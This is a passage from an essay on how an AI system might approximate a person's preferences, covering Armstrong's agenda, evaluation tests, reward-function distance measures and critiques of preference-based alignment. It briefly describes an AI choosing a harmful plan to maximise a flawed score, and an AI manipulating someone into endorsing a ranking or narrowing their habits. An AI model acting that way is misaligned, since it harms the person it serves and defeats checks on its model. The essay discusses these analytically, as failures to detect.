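The 1,000 plans show that this is at least possible. Suppose a second model scores each of the 999 ordinary plans at 0.3 instead of 0.5, but correctly gives the harmful plan 0. Its average error is about 0.2, 200 times as large as the first model's. Yet an assistant that uses it picks an ordinary plan, so its regret is zero. For safety, it matters much more that the model never overrates a terrible plan than that its scores are close on average. Armstrong can therefore accept an inaccurate approximation if he has a reason to expect its errors to be harmless.

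His main reason is that a very intelligent AI should recognise any failure that people can recognise. A reader of the agenda questioned whether this helps, because the agenda seemed to use a separate procedure to construct the utility function, which the designers would then give to the AI. In that case, the AI's intelligence is no evidence that the procedure works. An AI that maximised the first model's scores might understand that people would hate the harmful plan, but it would still choose that plan because its goal is a high score, not what people want.

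Armstrong replied that the designers would give the AI the definition of the ideal, an explanation of what its terms refer to, and valid ways to approximate it. The AI would then treat its current utility function as an estimate of the ideal, much as a program can approximate a statistical calculation that is too complex to do exactly. If it noticed that people would consider a plan a disaster, it would have a reason to correct the estimate.

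This answers the part of the objection that concerns the AI's motives, but it makes the outcome depend more on the designers' definition. They would have to express the ideal precisely enough that the AI pursued it rather than another goal that fits their instructions, and Armstrong has not solved the problem of what the terms refer to. When the reader asked why we should trust the ideal itself, Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda and said that more research was needed.

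His second reason is that the method includes all of a person's preferences, even very general ones. Preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth might, if extended wrongly to new situations, combine into a reason to kill everyone. A strong preference against killing everyone would then count heavily against that result. This is an advantage over a short list of principles, which might leave out something too obvious to mention. Armstrong also suggests that people, or an AI, could check the finished utility function against a few broad criteria before anyone uses it.

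Both safeguards work best for disasters that people would recognise immediately. Armstrong thinks we should be able to understand any failure as a failure, but he also mentions a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that is harder to recognise. In it, people hand over more and more of their thinking to automated systems until nothing of themselves remains. Each step might satisfy the preferences they have at the time, and someone asked to approve the next step might see nothing wrong.

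## Choosing among the candidate approximations

When all three activities are available to the person with the 20 evenings, the swaps preference recommends exercise, but the cautious ranking, which keeps only what the choices never contradict, recommends reading. The assistant has no list of the person's true preferences to check against, so it has to choose between the two by weaker tests.

### Six tests

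| What we want from an approximation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| It predicts new choices | Fit it to part of the record and count its errors on the rest |
| It leads to nearly the same actions as the person's preferences would | Work out the regret of its recommendations under each of the other plausible candidates |
| The person endorses it | Show them the ranking and the choices it overrides, along with a scrambled ranking to catch careless approval |
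| Small changes in the data or method don't alter it | Leave out one choice at a time, or use a similar method, and compare the recommendations |
| It doesn't reflect the AI's own influence | Compare it with choices the person made before they had the AI, or on days when the AI made no suggestions |
| It never leads to something the person would call a disaster | Find the actions it scores highest, including strange ones, and ask the person about them |

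These tests often conflict. For the person who regrets watching television every time, the most accurate model predicts more television, but the person would reject that model as a guide. An AI can win someone's endorsement of a ranking by talking them into it, which the influence test should catch. It can also improve its predictions by narrowing the person's habits.

Stability can conflict with accuracy, since an assistant that recommends exercise whatever the record contains is perfectly stable. On the 20 evenings, the stability test favours the swaps preference. Whichever evening is left out, that preference needs at most 2 swaps, while the next best ranking needs at least 8. The cautious ranking is less stable, because leaving out the evening when all three activities were on offer turns it into a cycle with no best option. But the swaps preference is stable mainly because 18 evenings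 outweigh the other two, and the two methods differ on whether they should.

The order of the tests matters too. Asking for endorsement can change what someone wants, so the assistant should test predictions first.

### The person's inconsistency and the model's limits

A model can fail to explain a choice because the person contradicted themselves or because the model is too simple. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, show how to separate the two:

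total misfit = the person's inconsistency + the model's restriction

The misfit between human preferences and the utility function that approximates them has two parts. The first remains even under the best possible utility function, so no ranking can remove it. The second comes from considering only some utility functions, and designers can reduce it by allowing more of them.

For the 20 evenings, we can measure misfit by counting the choices a ranking leaves unexplained. Suppose reading is the cheapest activity and exercise the most expensive, and the assistant assumes that the person cares only about cost. This allows two rankings, cheapest first or most expensive first. Cheapest first fits better, but it leaves the 9 choices of exercise over reading unexplained. The best of all six possible rankings leaves 2 choices unexplained, so the person's inconsistency accounts for 2 of the 9 and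 the assumption about cost for the other 7.

Halevy and colleagues applied the split to investment decisions. For each choice, they calculated how much of the budget they would have to remove before the person could no longer afford anything the utility function ranks above that choice. Their model had two adjustable numbers, one for aversion to risk and one for the weight the person gives the better outcome. Two participants from an earlier experiment show why the split is useful.

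| | Total misfit | Person's inconsistency | Model's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 320 | 13.22% | 0 | 13.22% |
| Participant 209 | 5.63% | 2.88% | 2.75% |

The model describes participant 209, who contradicted themselves 114 times, better than participant 320, who never did. An assistant that looked only at consistency would wrongly trust its model of participant 320 more.

In their own experiment, Halevy and colleagues could calculate how much of the misfit came from inconsistent choices and how much from the model's restriction for 200 people. For 149 of them, the restriction accounted for more than 90% of the misfit. The 149 include perfectly consistent people, whose misfit could only come from the restriction. Even so, designers shouldn't assume that whatever their model fails to explain is human error.

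The split also shows when a simpler model is good enough. Removing the parameter for the weight on the better outcome reduces the fuller model to ordinary expected utility. This increased the restriction part by less than 10% for 80 of the 196 people whom the fuller model described reasonably well.

### How much a model explains and how much it rules out

A model's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how accurate any model could be. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore measure where a model falls between a naive rule and the best achievable prediction:

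completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

In one dataset, 179 students gave 8,906 answers stating the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of various lotteries. The naive rule, which predicts that each answer will equal the lottery's average payout, has an error of 103.81. A table of the average answer to each lottery has the lowest achievable error, about 65.58. Cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities, has an error of 67.38. Its completeness, the share of the achievable reduction in error that it attains, is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. Expected utility has an error of 99.67 and is 11% complete.

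We can apply the same idea to one person by using their own consistency as the ceiling. If people repeat their usual answer 80% of the time, the written constitutions that predicted 64.5% of choices are about 48% complete, because they cover 14.5 of the 30 percentage points between guessing (50%) and the ceiling.

A model may score high only because it can fit anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this by generating random answers that meet a few basic conditions, such as giving better prizes a higher value. A model's restrictiveness is its average error on these random answers divided by the naive rule's error. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model fits all of them, and 1 means it does no better than the naive rule.

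| Adjustable numbers in the model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Two for probabilities, one for the value of money | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Two for probabilities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| One for probabilities, one for the value of money | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| One for the value of money (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The largest model is almost complete on real answers, but it is also 71% complete on random ones, which makes its success less impressive. The second model beats the third on both measures. Neither the second nor the fourth beats the other on both, and Fudenberg and colleagues let the analyst decide how to weigh the two measures. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead offers a single score based on everything a theory allows, not only its best fit.

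Restrictiveness also matters for rankings. If a person picks one activity from each possible pair of three activities, there are 8 possible patterns of choices, and 6 of them fit some ranking, so a fit is weak evidence that the person has a ranking. With ten activities, only about one pattern in 10 million fits a ranking, so even an approximate fit is much stronger evidence.

Both measures depend on what the record contains. A model could be 100% complete on a record that omits the weather and still recommend a bicycle ride in the rain. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) therefore also considers portability, or how well a model carries over to a new setting. According to the paper, economic models are likely to be more portable than flexible algorithms, though less accurate. An assistant that learned someone's preferences from their food shopping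 would need a portable model to advise them on investments.

### How far apart two candidates are

Abdel Sadek and colleagues order measures of closeness between reward functions from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that two functions lead to the same best action, and the strongest requires that they give the same scores in every case.

The weak kind is enough for one decision but can fail at the next. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B to C and an AI that learns the order A, C, B. The AI chooses correctly while A is available, but once it isn't, the AI chooses C, the worst option. Similarly, an assistant that ranked exercise first, television second and reading last would match the swaps preference whenever exercise was possible. When the gym closed, it would turn on the television, although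 the person has never chosen television over reading.

Comparing two reward functions by their scores doesn't work either. Multiplying every score in a reward function by 1,000 produces one that looks very different but recommends the same actions. If all the scores are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite look almost identical.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance avoids these problems in two steps. It first removes differences that can't affect the best policy, such as points that an AI gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores over a chosen range of situations:

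distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. If we score the three activities in each ranking 3, 2 and 1, the ranking exercise > television > reading is 0.5 from the swaps preference, and the reverse ranking is 0.87 from it.

A small EPIC distance limits the regret of acting on the wrong reward function. If an AI follows the best policy for R_B when R_A is correct, its regret is at most

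16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the correct rewards, and γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. K measures how badly the chosen range of situations under-represents those the AI will reach. With γ = 0.9 and K = 1, the limit is 160 times the distance times ‖R_A‖, so the guarantee is useful only when the distance is very small. There is no guarantee if the AI reaches situations outside the chosen range.

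Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this guarantee covers only the best policies, whereas a real AI may stop well short of the best. Their STARC distances cover any change of policy. If the distance between the learned and correct reward functions is small, switching to a policy that the learned function scores higher can't lose much by the correct one. If the distance is large, some such switch would lose a lot. The distance therefore gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, which EPIC doesn't do under this definition of regret.

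However, STARC depends on what actions lead to in a particular environment, so the result may not hold in another one. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC distances also need careful interpretation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart in its version, which runs from 0 to 1.

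A simpler result applies when a person has several priorities and the AI learns a weight for each. According to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), if the errors in the weights add up to at most ε, the regret is at most 2ε. Low regret doesn't imply accurate weights, though, because wrong weights can still lead to the right choice.

All these guarantees depend on comparing a candidate with the correct reward function, which researchers have in a benchmark but an assistant doesn't. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the candidates with each other, and trusting a large cluster of similar candidates more because several methods produced it. This tests whether the result is stable across methods, but the methods can share a mistake. For example, every method based on the assumption that people choose better options more often would rank reading above exercise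 for the person who rarely thinks of exercising.

### Finding the question that separates two methods

Two methods can fit the same record of choices about equally well and still predict different choices outside it. Halevy and colleagues used such differences to compare two ways of fitting their investment model. The usual way keeps the predicted choices as close as possible to the actual ones. Theirs minimises the misfit described above, so it also uses the fact that the person passed over every other affordable option.

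In the first part of the experiment, 203 people made 22 investment choices each, and a computer immediately fitted the model to each person's choices by both methods. It then constructed nine new choices for that person, each between a risky and a safe option, so that the two fitted models predicted opposite choices. Participants didn't know that their earlier answers had determined the later questions. Halevy and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recovery Methods*, present this design as a general way to compare methods.

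The new method predicted 986 of the 1,827 choices, or 54.0%. This is more than chance would explain but only slightly better than a coin toss. It predicted 62.5% of choices for the 29 people whom both methods described as seeking some risks.

People differed more than the average suggests. For 103 participants, about half, one of the two methods predicted at least seven of the nine choices, whereas random answers would produce this result for only about 18%. The new method did better for 61 of these people and the usual one for 42. These individual results matter more than the average for an assistant that serves one person, because the method that did better overall would have been the wrong choice for those 42. For the other 100 people, nine questions designed to distinguish the methods weren't enough to show which one suited them better.

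### Exercise or reading

To apply this to the 20 evenings, the assistant should first check whether exercise and television are both available tonight, because the two methods conflict only when they are.

Suppose all three activities are available. The assistant could ask whether the person would choose exercise or television if those were the only options. The swaps preference predicts exercise and the cautious ranking predicts television, so the answer would help the assistant choose between them. It would also be evidence about whether the one television evening was a slip. Without that evening, the person's choices between pairs no longer form a cycle. Asking which of the three activities the person wants tonight would be less useful, because the answer might reflect only tonight's mood.

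One answer isn't enough to choose between the methods. If the person follows their real preference 80% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the method that predicted it by 4. After three answers on different days, the odds are 64 to 1 if all three agree but only 4 to 1 if one differs. The assistant should write down both predictions before it asks, since the methods adjust to new data very differently. A single answer of "exercise" would make the cautious ranking accept exercise tonight as well, but moving exercise out of first place in the swaps preference would take many more answers of "television".

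If the answers favour exercise, the assistant can propose exercise as its default and ask the person to endorse it. It should mention that this overrides their choice to read on the one evening when they could have done anything. If they reply that they had a cold that evening, the assistant has learned something that neither method could represent, and should add illness to its record.

If the answers favour television, the person's choices do seem to form a cycle. In that case, the one evening when they had all the options is the best evidence of what they want when all are available, and it weakly supports reading. If they say they have no preference, more questions are unlikely to help.

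### When several candidates remain

These tests may leave the assistant with more than one candidate. The easiest solution is to act where the candidates agree, as they do when the only options are reading and television. Where they disagree, the assistant can weight them by probability, but it must first put their scores on a common scale. Variance normalisation, which philosophers have proposed for comparing rival moral theories, does this by subtracting each candidate's average score from its scores and dividing the results by the standard deviation.

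Suppose the first candidate has probability 0.6 and scores activities out of 100, and the second has probability 0.4 and scores them out of 1.

| | First candidate | Second candidate | First, normalised | Second, normalised | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 100 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.24 |
| Reading | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.49 |
| Television | 0 | 0.5 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.73 |

After normalisation, reading wins because it ranks first under one candidate and second under the other. Exercise would win only if the first candidate's probability were above 2/3. Without normalisation, exercise would win by 60 to 30.4, but only because the first candidate's numbers are bigger.

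Normalising gives both candidates the same influence per unit of probability, even when the person would hardly care about the choice if the second were right. As with mean-max normalisation, the result also depends on which options we include. Suppose we add cleaning the gutters, which the first candidate scores at −200 and the second at 0.5. Neither candidate ranks it first, but including it shrinks the normalised differences between the first candidate's other scores, so exercise now needs a probability of about 87%.

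The assistant can also ask the person to decide. This makes most sense when the candidates disagree and a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, as with the year's membership of the running club. For a single evening, it can suggest reading and let the person change the plan. Minimax regret is another option if the assistant doesn't trust its probabilities.

### Who chooses the criteria

Someone who wants an AI to follow their habits will give most weight to prediction, while someone who wants help changing those habits will care more about endorsement. The weight a person gives each criterion is therefore also a preference, and it can be contradictory or uncertain too. If an AI needs criteria to approximate that preference, it seems to need further criteria to choose those, and so on without end.

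One way to choose is to let the person's meta-preferences decide. This respects the person, and in practice the regress often stops early. If prediction, endorsement and stability all favour reading over television, the AI doesn't need to know how much weight the person gives each criterion. But when the criteria conflict, the AI has to interpret what the person says about them, and it needs a starting method for that. Armstrong's plan also needs a starting point, since the person's meta-preferences adjust a default that the designers chose.

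Since designers have to supply some normative assumptions anyway, they could choose the criteria themselves and publish them. Users could then object to the choice, which they can't do if it is hidden in a training method. But a company may prefer criteria that suit its business, such as how well an approximation predicts what people will click on.

A third approach is to focus more on the result than on how the AI reached it. People who disagree about how to weigh prediction against endorsement may still agree that an assistant which isolates someone from their friends has failed. Checking for such failures seems the safest place to start because it requires the least agreement. The check still relies on preferences, but only strong and widely shared ones. However, it can only rule candidates out, so it couldn't choose between one that favors exercise and one that favors reading. It therefore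 works best as a limit on defaults that designers publish and users can change.

### Whether preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to most of this procedure. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out what matters most. When someone's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to match them. They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. In their view, an AI with a broader role should follow the standards of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

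Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the field has neglected this question. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a substitute. They probably overestimated how common this is, because they selected the papers from those citing four influential works, all closely associated with training AI on human feedback. Their finding also doesn't show that the substitution leads to worse AI.

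In the example of the 20 evenings, the two approaches would lead to similar behaviour. A good assistant would suggest something reasonable, ask when it was unsure and accept the answer, without deciding for the person whether they are really a reader or an athlete. It would still have to approximate their preferences, because it would need some idea of what they were likely to enjoy. Standards can also conflict, for instance when respecting someone's wishes means letting them neglect their health.

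The disagreement matters more for an AI that acts widely and without supervision. Armstrong wants such an AI to have a utility function that covers every situation, which makes errors in the approximation very damaging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think no approximation of one person's preferences should have that much authority, however well it does on the six tests. Their alternative limits the harm from a bad approximation, but it depends on people agreeing about what a good assistant would do in situations nobody has faced.
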